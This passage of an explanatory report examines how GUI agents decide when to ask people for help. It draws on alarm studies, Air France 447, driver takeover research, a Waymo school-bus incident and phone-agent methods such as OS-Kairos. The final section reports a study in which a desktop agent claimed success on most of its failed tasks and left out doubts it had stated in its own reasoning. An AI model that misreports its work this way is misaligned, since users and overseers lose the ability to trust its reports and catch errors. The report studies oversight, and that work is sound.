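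Individual volunteers had earlier labelled about 96% of photographs in the wider collection correctly. The participants were different people and the 80 photographs were a selected set, but the gap still suggests that someone who is excellent at a task overall may do much worse on the cases a model defers. Bondi and colleagues caution that the effects of the messages may not hold for other data or for people with more expertise.

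They did not hold for doctors who received only part of a model's advice. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and a model predicted each condition separately. For one group, the experimenters replaced the model's wrong predictions, and a few right ones, with a message that the model "defers to you".

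On these difficult diagnoses, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI, 50% of the time when they saw the wrong predictions, and 55% of the time when the model deferred. The difference between 55% and 62% was not statistically significant. But clinicians failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment when the model deferred, compared with 31% without AI, a significant difference. They had all ticked a box confirming that a deferral expressed no opinion. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have read it as a sign that the condition was absent, or that the predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention to the other conditions.

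An agent that fills in nine fields of a form and asks a person about the tenth similarly gives advice on some fields and none on others. The person's answer to the tenth may depend on what the agent put in the other nine. Designers therefore need to measure how well people answer requests while working with the agent, because their accuracy when working alone can be misleading.

### The threshold trade-off

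The confidence threshold determines how many requests the person gets and how likely each one is to concern a real error. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps and would get 100 wrong. With a moderate threshold, 120 steps score too low and trigger requests, and 60 of them are wrong. Half the requests then concern a real error, and 40 of the 880 steps without a request are wrong (about 4.5%).

A stricter threshold requires a higher score before the agent may act alone. It catches more errors, but it also sends the person steps that the agent was fairly sure about, most of which are right. Suppose 400 steps now score too low, and 80 of them are wrong. The person has more than three times as many requests to answer, and only one in five concerns an error. Of the 600 steps without a request, 20 are wrong (about 3.3%). Requests are now much less informative, which tends to reduce compliance, while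 a step without a request is slightly more likely to be right.

Three quantities determine how many errors the person and the agent catch together. Let r be the trigger's recall, c the rate at which people correct flagged errors, and s the rate at which they notice silent ones. Out of N errors, the trigger flags rN, and people correct crN of them. The other (1 − r)N are silent, and people notice s(1 − r)N. Adding the two and dividing by N gives the share caught:

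D = r·c + (1 − r)·s.

The formula for the gauge experiments, D = r + (1 − r)h, is the special case in which people correct every flagged error. The numbers below illustrate what can happen to 100 errors when c and s change.

| Situation | r | c | s | Flagged errors corrected | Silent errors noticed | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person still checks between requests | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 48 | 12 | 60 |
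| Trust has reduced checking | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Stricter threshold, with more requests | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 48 | 1 | 49 |

In the second row, the agent performs as well as in the first, and the person answers requests just as well. The person catches ten fewer errors, all of which they used to notice unprompted. In the third row, the trigger flags 20 more errors, but the person handles requests less carefully, so the number of flagged errors corrected stays at 48.

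The stricter threshold would have helped if c had stayed above about 0.61 or if s had risen above 0.10. A rise in s is possible, because false alarms made Dixon and colleagues' participants check more while the alarm was silent. The extra checking would interfere with the person's other work, as it did for those participants.

The loss of checking matters more when recall is low. If s falls from 0.3 to 0.05, people miss ten more errors out of 100 when r is 0.6, but only two or three more when r is 0.9. CURA, a test of whether agents report their own failures, gives some idea of the recall of real agents.

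The formula counts a wrong date and a wrong payment as equal, and it leaves out the mistakes people make when they answer needless requests. These mistakes may be common. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, participants with the false-alarm-prone alert reported a failure in response to 35% of the false alarms, even though the gauge was normal. If an agent keeps asking a person about correct steps, the person may likewise change some of them to wrong ones.

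## Aircraft and cars that hand control to a person

Participants in an alarm experiment can misread a gauge without hurting anyone and start afresh on the next trial, but pilots and drivers take over from moving machines and may not get a second attempt. Some of these handovers are much closer to a GUI agent's request than others. An autopilot that disconnects returns the whole task at once, without a request. A partly automated car alerts its driver to take the wheel. A driverless car can stop, send a question to a remote operator and act on the answer, which is very nearly what a confidence-triggered agent does.

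### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's civil aviation investigators, the BEA, reconstructs the flight's last minutes from its flight recorders, recovered from the seabed 23 months after the crash.

The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes before the trouble began. The less experienced of the two remaining co-pilots was flying. He had 807 hours on this type of aircraft, and his colleague had 4,479. They were cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet, at night and in cloud. Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes through which an aircraft measures its airspeed. The flight computers compare several speed readings, and when these suddenly disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, followed by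 the automatic thrust control. The engines and flight controls were working normally. This trigger resembles low confidence, because the automation stopped when its inputs no longer appeared reliable.

A visual warning and a loud alarm alerted the co-pilots that the autopilot was off, but they had to find out why for themselves. The cockpit's central monitoring display listed several consequences of the fault, such as the loss of automatic thrust and a change in the flight control mode, which removed the aircraft's usual protection against stalling. (In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up.) No message showed that the airspeed readings disagreed, although the computers had detected this.

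When airspeed readings are unreliable, the crew is supposed to set a known nose angle and thrust, which keeps the aircraft level, and then work out which readings are wrong. Instead, the co-pilot who was flying made large corrections to a roll and pulled the nose up sharply. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, his colleague remarked that they had lost the speeds, but neither man called for the procedure. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, lost speed, and in less than a minute left the range of conditions in which it could fly. A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it.

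The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was already falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection. The initial fault, an incorrect speed reading, lasted 29 seconds on the left-hand display and at most 61 seconds on the right-hand one.

This was equivalent to a GUI agent flagging an error. The automation detected its problem almost at once and a person responded within seconds, but he made the situation worse, so even a handover trigger that caught every error would not have saved the flight.

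### Situation awareness, startle, training and displays

The recordings suggest that the pilots were still paying attention before the handover. In the last few minutes, the co-pilots discussed the weather, warned the cabin crew about turbulence, adjusted the radar and turned 12 degrees to avoid a cloud. The BEA heard no sign of drowsiness. The speed readings began to go wrong only about a second before the autopilot disconnected, so even a pilot watching the display could hardly have caught the fault first.

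The crew's situation awareness broke down mainly after the handover. The co-pilot who was not flying turned to the messages on the monitoring display and at first did not notice that the aircraft was climbing. Neither co-pilot recognised the stall. The captain had missed the whole sequence. When he returned, the aircraft was near the altitude at which he had left it but was falling fast, and his colleagues could tell him only that they had lost control and had tried everything. The investigators thought he would have had to question them about what had happened, and there was no time.

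The BEA attributes the violence of the first control movements to surprise and emotional shock, made worse by a lack of practice. It had much more difficulty explaining why the co-pilot kept raising the nose. The possible reasons it lists include mental overload, a fixation on the roll, and a wish to climb that he had expressed before the autopilot disconnected.

Poor training is a different problem from skills that fade with disuse. Neither co-pilot had ever trained for this procedure, or for flying by hand, at high altitude. Both had practised with unreliable airspeed in a simulator a few months earlier, but in that exercise the instruments disagreed without any of the messages that crowded the display on the real flight. They had practised stalls at low altitude, knowing that the warning was coming. Ordinary work could not fill these gaps, because the autopilot normally flies the aircraft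 at cruising height. Bainbridge had described the same problem in industrial plants.

The displays and stall warning also gave misleading cues after the handover. The flight director, a pair of crossbars that guides the pilot's steering, disappeared and reappeared several times, and for nearly a minute it was set for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings on which the stall warning depended, and the warning stopped although the stall was at its worst. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the alarm started again. At least twice, he then raised the nose and the alarm stopped.

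The BEA does not say how much each of these causes contributed, but it did compare the flight with 17 similar events. Those crews also found the situation hard to analyse and rarely used the procedure, and many dismissed the stall warning as inconsistent with everything else. They seem to have survived largely because they stayed close to their flight path while they were confused. The crew of Air France 447 was similarly confused but also made an unusual and sustained control input.

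For GUI agents, the most useful lesson is that a request for help should identify the problem. An agent that reports "I could not complete this step" gives only the consequence, as the monitoring display did, and leaves the diagnosis to a user who has only just turned to the task. "The calendar shows April, but you asked for March" identifies the problem and takes no longer to read, but the agent can write this only if it has identified the problem itself.

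### Takeover requests in cars

The standards body SAE International defines levels of driving automation. At level 2, the car can steer and control its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At level 3, the driver may do something else until the car issues a takeover request, for example because lane markings are missing or something is blocking the road. A level 3 driver reading a magazine is in much the same position as someone writing a report while a GUI agent books their train, except that the car keeps moving while the driver works out what is wrong.

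Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They defined takeover time as the interval between a request, or a critical event on the road, and the driver's first intervention by steering, braking or pressing a button. The average was 2.72 seconds. Averages in individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

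Many of the studies compared two conditions directly. These are some of the average differences:

| Condition | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the car reaches its limit | 1.35 s longer |
| Driver is using a handheld device | 1.33 s longer |
| Driver is doing a hands-free visual task | 0.29 s longer |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s shorter |
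| Car issues a request, compared with no request | 0.58 s shorter |
| Driver can anticipate the request | 0.54 s shorter |

The last comparison comes from five studies or fewer. The others are statistically significant.

Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time, and this is probably a good sign. Zhang and colleagues distinguish how quickly people can intervene from how quickly they want to. When drivers have time, they check their mirrors and adjust their seating position before they take the wheel. When they are rushed, they may respond very fast and then brake or swerve dangerously. A short takeover time can therefore indicate an emergency, and Zhang and colleagues argue that designers should not aim for it.

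Allowing drivers only the average 2.72 seconds to take control would be unsafe, because crashes depend on the slowest responses, which an average conceals. The average also leaves out drivers who never responded, and nearly all the studies used simulators. Two earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues cite suggested that seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver and that ten seconds seems adequate, though neither figure is a guarantee.

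The main weakness of these studies as evidence about oversight is that they measure how quickly the driver first acts. A driver can grab the wheel in two seconds without knowing what is in the next lane. Similarly, a company that judged employees by how fast they answered an agent's requests might reward those who read the requests least carefully.

Practice made a large difference, with drivers taking over about one second faster the second time than the first. Zhang and colleagues conclude that preparing and training drivers would help more than inventing new kinds of takeover request. But someone who has just had one takeover in an experiment has good reason to expect another. A user whose agent asks for help once a month would presumably benefit much less from practice.

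### A car that did not ask

Takeover studies usually test how people respond to a signal, but automation can also fail without one. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when people supervise a very reliable car and it fails to respond to an obstacle. In two of their three test-track experiments, 76 drivers faced the same kind of obstacle after half an hour of uneventful automated driving.

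*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), a second paper on these drivers, describes the design in detail. Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo that followed another car at up to 70 km/h. The Volvo appeared to drive itself, but a safety driver in the back seat was secretly part of the system. The experimenters told participants that they had to supervise the car and that it could not deal with certain hazards, including objects in the lane. Sixteen participants read these instructions, and the other 60 received classroom training. Participants who looked away from the road too often or for too long received a message to pay attention. Some also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

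After 30 minutes, the road passed over a crest and a stationary object, either a garbage bag or an inflatable car, came into view about 11 seconds ahead. The car in front soon hid it again, then swerved out of the lane and fully revealed it about three seconds before impact. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Three seconds is short, but the other 55 drivers avoided the crash, and drivers in the urgent situations that Zhang and colleagues pooled took over in 2.25 seconds on average. Those who crashed were later at every stage, from the first sign of surprise to steering and braking, and some never put their hands on the wheel. Requiring hands on the wheel did not change the crash rate or how drivers responded.

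Almost all the drivers who crashed (95%) said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. Victor and colleagues conclude that to supervise a car, drivers must understand that they have to act, as well as look in the right direction. These drivers could see the object but expected the car to steer around it, so their situation awareness was incomplete.

Pipkorn and colleagues found that every driver who crashed reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the situation. This is weak evidence that trust caused the crashes, because the experimenters asked about it afterwards, and someone who has just driven into a garbage bag may report high trust to explain why. The drivers were looking at the object just before they hit it, but a separate analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues summarise found that about 70% of them had looked at the road relatively little during the preceding half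 hour, so describing them as attentive needs qualification. The setting may also have influenced the results, since two staff members were sitting in the back and the obstacles were soft.

Pipkorn and colleagues call the event a declared system limitation, and reserve "silent failure" for cases where a system does not work as intended. The distinction matters to a manufacturer, but both look the same to the driver because the car keeps going without requesting a takeover. The event was a silent error by the definition used for GUI agents.

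The experiment also casts doubt on whether showing users a GUI agent's screen at all times would keep them from relying on it too much. The woman with the train ticket might watch the agent click 19 April and assume that it would correct the month on the next page, or that the site displayed dates in an odd way. She would have all the information she needed, but would still have to realise that nobody else would act on it. A general warning that agents make mistakes may not be enough either, because these drivers had received a much more specific warning.

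### A driverless car's question about a school bus

Waymo's driverless cars operate at SAE level 4. Within a permitted area they do all the driving themselves, and they should come to a safe stop without a driver if something goes wrong. They can also contact a remote assistant, a person elsewhere who gives the car information or advice and may do more than answer questions. After a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, called the emergency services and later directed the car to move to the kerb, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

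NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account of an ongoing investigation, describes a case in Austin, Texas, in which a remote assistant gave a wrong answer. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus had stopped to load children on a five-lane road with no central divider. Its red lights were flashing and both of its stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car approaching from the opposite direction stopped, as Texas law requires, and was the first vehicle to do so.

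Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance. A fourth car passed before an assistant in Novi replied "No". The Waymo car then set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

Similar incidents had already happened in Austin. According to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), Waymo had recalled its vehicles the month before, after Texas officials reported at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. The recall was a software update for 3,067 vehicles. The NTSB describes a remote assistant's answer in only one of these incidents, so remote assistants should not be blamed for all of them. School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, reports that a US Senate investigation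 has raised concerns about how companies use remote assistance.

The NTSB's account does not explain why the assistant answered "No". It does not describe what was on the assistant's screen, how much of the preceding scene the assistant had seen, or how long the answer took. The passing traffic could have suggested that the bus was not loading, or the lights might have been hard to see. The prompt's wording could also have contributed. It combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so it is unclear which one the assistant was answering.

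The car had correctly stopped, and would have stayed within the law if it had waited for the bus to leave. The human's answer led it to break the law instead. False alarms in the laboratory led people into similar mistakes. Asking a person for help can introduce errors as well as correct them.

One of the two possible mistakes was also much more dangerous than the other. A wrong "Yes" would only have made the car wait unnecessarily, but the assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past a bus that was picking up children. A designer could ask for a second opinion or more evidence when an answer would let the system do something dangerous. The same principle would suit an agent that asks whether it may delete a folder, since the user may lose the folder by answering "Yes" but only a little time by answering "No".

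The incident shows that a system can detect its uncertainty, stop safely, ask a relevant question, and still go wrong because of the reply. It does not establish that the remote assistant was complacent, or how often remote assistants are wrong. Calculating that error rate would require the number of questions they answer and the number they answer correctly, and the NTSB gives neither.

### How much difference does time make?

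The co-pilots of Air France 447 had less than a minute before their aircraft left its safe range, and the drivers on the test track had about three seconds. A GUI agent can usually wait. The woman can finish her paragraph before she turns to the page with two train fares, and a paused run in Copilot Studio stays paused until its deadline. The extra time should remove most of the harm from startle, and it lets people read instructions, look something up or ask a colleague.

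While an agent waits for a person to reply, the website may log it out, a seat may sell, or a price may change. If the agent then relies on an old screenshot, it may click the wrong thing even if the person answered correctly. It therefore needs to check the screen again before acting on the reply, and sometimes it needs to ask a new question.

A person given more time may still not learn what they missed. The Waymo car had stopped before it sent its question, and the answer was still wrong. Drivers use extra seconds to check their mirrors because the mirrors are in front of them and they know what to look for, but a Copilot Studio reviewer has to search for the agent's earlier steps. Thinking longer about the two fares would not have shown the woman that both were for April.

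A better comparison is with the captain who returned to the cockpit. If his aircraft could have stayed still in the air for an hour, he could have asked the co-pilots what they had done in the previous 90 seconds and compared their answers with the instruments, and he might well have recognised the stall. Someone taking over from a paused GUI agent can reconstruct what happened in this way only if the agent keeps a readable record of its earlier steps and the person has some reason to consult it. A narrow question about the current step gives them very little reason to do so.

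Silent errors bring back the time pressure, because the agent does not pause and the user must notice the wrong click before it becomes hard to undo. If the agent takes four seconds per step and buys the ticket ten steps after choosing the wrong month, the woman has 40 seconds. That is far longer than the drivers had, but they were sitting at the wheel with the road in front of them, and she is writing a report in another window.

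## OS-Kairos: a phone agent trained to score its own confidence

The woman with the train ticket has 40 seconds to catch the wrong month, but nothing prompts her to look unless the agent gives that click a low score. Much therefore depends on where the score comes from and how often a wrong step gets a high one. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) built *OS-Kairos*, a phone agent that scores each of its actions from 1 to 5. They published enough figures to estimate how often it should have asked for help but did not.

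OS-Kairos is designed to prevent what the paper calls over-execution, in which an agent carries on with a step it cannot do. This can happen when an instruction leaves out a detail, an app has logged the user out, or a pop-up covers the button the agent needs.

### How the agent learns its score

Cheng and colleagues started with OS-Atlas-Pro-7B, an open model that could already operate a phone. They collected 1,000 awkward instructions in English and Chinese and ran this base agent on real phones, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as its critic. GPT-4o broke each instruction into a list of steps. At every screen, both models proposed an action. GPT-4o then used its own proposal as the reference answer and scored the base agent's from 1 (cannot achieve the goal) to 5 (certainly will). If the score was 5, the phone carried out the base agent's action. Otherwise it carried out GPT-4o's, so that the run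 could get past the mistake.

In one of the paper's examples, a shopping task, the base agent opens the Amazon app correctly, but at the fifth step it proposes scrolling up when it should tap the filter button. GPT-4o's instructions allow a score of at most 3 when the two proposals are different kinds of action, so the scroll gets a low score.

After checking and correcting the recordings, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) the base agent on 80% of them to output an action followed by a score. *Mobile-Aptus* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, explains that this training aims to leave the agent's choice of actions unchanged. The agent therefore learns to give the scroll a low score without learning to tap the filter button instead.

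Suppose the trained agent gets a similar shopping task. It opens Amazon and searches for the product, scoring each action 5. On the results page, it proposes scrolling up and scores that action 2. This is below the usual threshold of 4, so it stops and asks for help. The person taps the filter button, and the agent takes a new screenshot and continues. The person could have chosen that tap without knowing what the agent had typed into the search box.

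The agent's confidence is a prediction of how GPT-4o would rate the action. If GPT-4o tends to make the same mistake as the base agent, the training data will teach the agent to be confident in that mistake unless someone corrects the recording. GPT-4o chose the right action on 76.35% of steps when it did the test tasks itself. The agent was right about whether to ask for help on 86.87% of steps with GPT-4o as the critic, but on only 57.63% with Qwen-VL-Max.

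Simply prompting the base agent to ask when it was unsure worked much less well. It completed 9.94% of the test tasks, fewer than without the prompt.

### Who gave the help

Cheng and colleagues tested the agent on the remaining 20% of their recordings and on two established collections of phone tasks, AITZ and Meta-GUI. These are the shares of tasks completed:

| Test | Base agent | Base agent after ordinary fine-tuning | OS-Kairos, with help |
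|---|---|---|---|
| Their own difficult set | 14.29% | 55.90% | 88.20% |
| AITZ | 0% | 11.15% | 24.51% |
| Meta-GUI | 0.42% | 57.29% | 87.71% |

These tests had no human participants. The agents received recorded screens and had to produce the action recorded for each one. When OS-Kairos triggered a handover, the experimenters supplied the recorded action, so the help was always right. The base agent and the fine-tuned agent got no help.

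OS-Kairos received the right answer on 37.28% of the steps in the difficult set. A fairer comparison would give the other agents the right answer on the same share of steps, chosen at random. The base agent would then get about 76% of steps right instead of 61.36%, and the fine-tuned agent about 90% instead of 84.78%. OS-Kairos got 95.90%, so choosing when to ask does help, but less than the table suggests.

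Cheng and colleagues also tried a threshold of 2, at which OS-Kairos asked for help on 19% of steps and completed 55.28% of tasks. They correctly describe this completion rate as comparable to the fine-tuned agent's, but the fine-tuned agent achieved its rate without asking for help.

On Meta-GUI, the base agent got 23.59% of steps right and OS-Kairos got 96.36%. If training left the agent's own ability unchanged, the helper's recorded answers must have supplied at least about 73% of the steps. A person who supplied that many would still be in the loop but would gain little from having an agent.

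People helped the agent only in a live test, in which Cheng and colleagues ran 50 of the instructions on real phones and capped each run at ten steps. OS-Kairos completed 70% of the tasks when a person answered its requests and 32% when GPT-4o did. GPT-4o completed 36% on its own, so it was a poor helper. How much a request helps evidently depends on who answers it, as with the Waymo car's question about the school bus.

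The human result is lower than the 88.20% on recorded screens, though the two tests differ in several ways. Cheng and colleagues do not break down the 15 failed tasks by cause. Some may have failed because the helper gave a wrong answer, and others because the agent never asked.

### How often it should have asked

Cheng and colleagues report three measures of the trigger:

- Human intervention success rate is the share of all steps on which the agent was right to ask or right not to ask (86.87%).
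- Intervention precision is the share of requests that were necessary (70.75%).
- Autonomous precision is the share of unflagged steps that needed no help (96.44%).

A step needs help, by these measures, if GPT-4o scored the base agent's action below the threshold.

The OS-Kairos paper does not report trigger recall, but it can be calculated from the other figures. The agent asked for help on 37.28% of steps, and 70.75% of those requests were necessary, so necessary requests made up 26.4% of all steps. Based on GPT-4o's scores, 28.60% of steps needed help. The trigger therefore flagged about 92% of the steps that needed help and missed the rest, about 2.2% of all steps.

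Judged against the recorded answers, OS-Kairos got 4.10% of steps wrong, all of them unflagged, because every flagged step counted as correct. That is nearly twice the 2.2% implied by GPT-4o's scores, and it means that about one unflagged step in fifteen was wrong. GPT-4o seems to have been a lenient critic, because its scores marked only 28.60% of steps as needing help, while the base agent's actions differed from the recorded ones on 38.64%.

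Some of these errors may have been harmless, because the test marks an action as wrong if it differs from the recorded one, even if it would have worked. But it also accepts any tap within 14% of the screen's width of the correct point. That is about the width of one day in a full-screen phone calendar, so an agent could choose the 18th instead of the 19th and still have the step marked correct.

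### Small error rates in long tasks

A task succeeds only if every step in it does. In their appendix, Cheng and colleagues write the probability of completing a task of k steps as the product of the probabilities for each step:

P(task) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ.

One hard step can therefore ruin an otherwise easy task. If an agent has a 98% chance of getting each of four steps right and a 20% chance on a fifth, it completes the task about 18% of the time. If someone else reliably does the fifth step, it completes the task about 92% of the time. This is why a single request for help can raise the completion rate so much, provided the agent makes it at the right step.

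The same multiplication works against the agent on the steps where it does not ask. Suppose that the helper is always right and that the agent gets each unflagged step wrong with probability e. The chance of completing n unflagged steps without a silent error is (1 − e)ⁿ:

| Unflagged steps that are wrong | 5 unflagged steps | 20 unflagged steps | 50 unflagged steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5% (OS-Kairos on its own test set) | 71% | 26% | 3% |
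| 2% | 90% | 67% | 36% |
| 0.5% | 98% | 90% | 78% |

The tasks in the difficult set take only about five steps, of which about three are unflagged. A longer job, such as entering a batch of invoices, could easily involve 50 unflagged steps. Even if the agent got one in 200 of those steps wrong, it would make at least one unflagged error in more than a fifth of such jobs.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from them. Errors often cluster in the same task, so more tasks are error-free than the formula predicts. It predicts a completion rate of about 82% for three unflagged steps, while OS-Kairos completed 88.20% of its tasks. An agent on a live phone may also notice that it opened the wrong page and go back, which a test on recorded screens cannot show.

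On AITZ, OS-Kairos asked for help an average of 5.78 times per task, according to Wu and colleagues. It failed three-quarters of the tasks even though every answer it received was correct. Each failure involved at least one step on which it did not ask for help.

A person who checks between requests reduces e. In the middle row of the table, correcting half of the silent errors would raise the chance of completing 50 unflagged steps from 36% to about 61%. Unprompted correction helps more in long tasks, but people are also most likely to leave long tasks running while they do something else.

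### The helper as a source of correct actions

Cheng and colleagues describe a system in which the agent sends a request and receives guidance for the current step. The human helper in the live test must have read the screen and decided what to do, but Cheng and colleagues do not report who the helper was, how long the answers took or how many were wrong. They also do not report any measure of the helper's situation awareness, workload or trust, or of whether the helper noticed errors that the agent had not flagged.

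This design was reasonable for testing whether an agent could learn to recognise steps beyond its ability, since perfect answers keep the helper's mistakes from obscuring the result. But it fixes the rate at which people correct flagged errors at 100% and, because nobody watches the agent, the rate at which they notice silent errors at zero. The alarm experiments suggest that both rates depend on how the trigger behaves.

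The live test could have measured some of this, but it was short. Wu and colleagues counted 0.96 requests from the agent per task, or about 48 in all. Someone who answers 48 requests in an experiment knows more are coming, much like the drivers who responded a second faster to their second takeover.

### Fewer requests, more silent errors

Mobile-Aptus is designed to reduce needless requests, which Wu and colleagues call over-soliciting. They warn that these requests can overload and frustrate users and make them lose trust in the agent. Their method finds training steps where the agent's score fell on the wrong side of the threshold, finds similar screens, and trains the agent to prefer the right score to a wrong one.

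On the difficult set, intervention precision rose from 70.75% to 84.83%, and requests fell from 1.59 per task to 1.06. But the agent completed only 68.32% of tasks, compared with 88.20% for OS-Kairos. By the same calculation as before, its trigger recall was about 74%, down from 92%. Steps that needed help but got none rose from about 2.2% of all steps to about 7.6%.

Wu and colleagues argue that task success is a poor measure of an agent that can ask for help, because an agent that asked at every step would always succeed. They prefer intervention precision and the human intervention success rate. They are right about task success, but precision does not count silent errors. The human intervention success rate counts a missed request as no worse than a needless one, and it rose slightly, from 86.87% to 88.62%, while silent errors more than tripled.

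This is a mixed improvement for the person overseeing the agent. They get a third fewer requests, and each is more likely to matter, which should encourage them to take requests seriously. But they must now correct more errors without being prompted, and they have fewer occasions to look at the screen. Wu and colleagues measured neither effect. On real phones, Mobile-Aptus completed 62% of 50 tasks and OS-Kairos 70%, a difference of only four tasks.

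### Other ways to decide when to ask

*GEM* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) detects inputs that differ from the agent's training data, rather than low confidence scores. It measures how far the agent's internal representation of each training screenshot and instruction is from the average, then fits a set of bell curves to these distances. If the distance for a new input falls well outside every curve, the agent stops and notifies the user.

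With an agent trained on AITZ, GEM separated AITZ from three other phone collections with 100% accuracy. Methods based on uncertainty in the agent's output did much worse, and on computer and browser tasks they were not far above chance. Their poor results may not apply to OS-Kairos's score, because OS-Kairos was trained to predict errors and these methods were not.

An unfamiliar input is also different from a wrong action. An agent may handle a new app well, or choose the wrong month on a familiar booking site, and GEM would not flag the second case. GEM's accuracy on phone tasks was only 33% with OS-Atlas-Pro-7B, the model behind OS-Kairos. GEM's developers attribute this to the model having already seen most of the test collections during training. In a mixed test, handing the unfamiliar inputs to GPT-4o raised the share of correct steps from 49.38% to 58.78%, so about four steps in ten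 were still wrong.

*VeriOS* has the agent classify the situation instead of scoring its action. The agent must act if it judges the situation normal and ask a question if it judges it untrustworthy, for example because a strange pop-up has appeared. It then uses the person's reply, such as an instruction to click "Close", to choose an action. To prevent repeated questions, the agent is not allowed to ask again at that step, so it cannot query a vague or mistaken reply before acting on it.

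Several newer methods estimate confidence in the position of a click. *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards a model both for clicking in the right place and for giving a confidence that matches its accuracy. *SafeGround* (2026) samples a model's answer for the same click several times, treats a wide spread of answers as uncertainty, and sets its threshold with a statistical guarantee. Such methods should help when an agent has chosen a button but may miss it. They would probably not have helped the woman with the train ticket, because her agent accurately clicked the date it had chosen, which was the 19th of the wrong month.

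*Coati* (November 2026), a phone agent, sends many of its doubtful steps to a slower reasoning model. Users choose between three modes, and in the strictest, the fast model handles only steps that serve a clear goal and have a confidence of at least 0.8. The agent can still ask a person. If the reasoning model resolves most of the doubtful steps, the person will get fewer requests, and those that remain will tend to be the hardest. Bainbridge's concern about operators who are left with only the difficult parts of a job would then apply even more strongly.

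### Attention over days and weeks

The tests of OS-Kairos, GEM and Mobile-Aptus did not examine whether people stay vigilant as they get used to the agent. Newer work mostly measures other things. *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* (2026), which surveys ways to estimate a GUI agent's confidence, finds that evaluation focuses on whether the agent clicks in the right place or gets the step right. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) reviews a wider class of systems that decide when to act, ask or wait. It finds that the evidence comes mainly from constructed examples, replayed data and short simulations, and calls for studies that follow users over time.

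*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) comes somewhat closer. Its participants read four simulated logs, each covering a week of an agent's work on tasks such as grocery shopping and scheduling deliveries. The agent respected the user's wishes about when to act and when to ask in only some of the logs. Participants rated their trust in the agent at simulated days 2, 4 and 7. But they read about the agent instead of using it for a week, and every task in the logs ended correctly, so they had no wrong results to catch.

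## CURA: do capable agents report their own failures?

An agent that doesn't ask for help during a task can still report at the end that the task failed. That would be too late to stop a payment, but it would prompt the woman with the train ticket to check her booking. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) studied a capable desktop agent that never reported failure at the end of a task.

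The agent attempted 361 tasks from OSWorld, a standard set of jobs on an Ubuntu desktop, such as brightening a picture on a slide and saving the result. It used one model, qwen3.7-plus, for three stages: a preliminary check of whether the task was possible, a planner that wrote a list of milestones, and an executor that worked on the screen for up to 100 steps. Its average score was 82.9 out of 100, above the human reference of 72.4. It fully solved 290 tasks and failed 71, though it earned partial credit on 13 of those.

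### What the agent reported at the end

Of the 71 failures, 64 (90%) ended with a claim of success. Six ran out of steps, and a content filter stopped the other one. The executor had a tool for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls to the model. Only three of the 64 false claims mentioned any obstacle.

A user could learn almost nothing from the agent's claim of success, because these claims were right 80.7% of the time and the agent fully solved 80.3% of all tasks. The length of the run was more informative. Claims made within ten steps were right 88% of the time, compared with 41% for claims made after more than 50 steps.

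In its reasoning, the executor often expressed doubts that it left out of its report. During one failed task, it wrote, "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible," and then reported completion. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception.

The executor's instructions explain part of this. One passage told it to declare failure as soon as it thought a task was impossible. Another told it to reserve the failure tool for unrecoverable errors, such as a lost connection, and not to second-guess the preliminary check. That check wrongly passed seven impossible tasks. On four of them, the executor concluded in its reasoning that the task was impossible, then deferred to the check. But the other 57 false claims were about possible tasks. The instructions may have discouraged the executor from declaring failure on those too, but Kumar and colleagues did not test the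 executor without these instructions.

The preliminary check was much better at judging what the agent could do. It refused 20 of the 27 impossible tasks and none of the possible ones. So the same model could recognise many impossible tasks when it had to decide whether a task was possible before starting, had tools to investigate, and could refuse as a normal option. The check's instructions described in detail what the benchmark counts as impossible, so it might do worse elsewhere. In *WindowsWorld* (2026), a test of agents in professional software, the best model handled only 25% of impossible tasks correctly.

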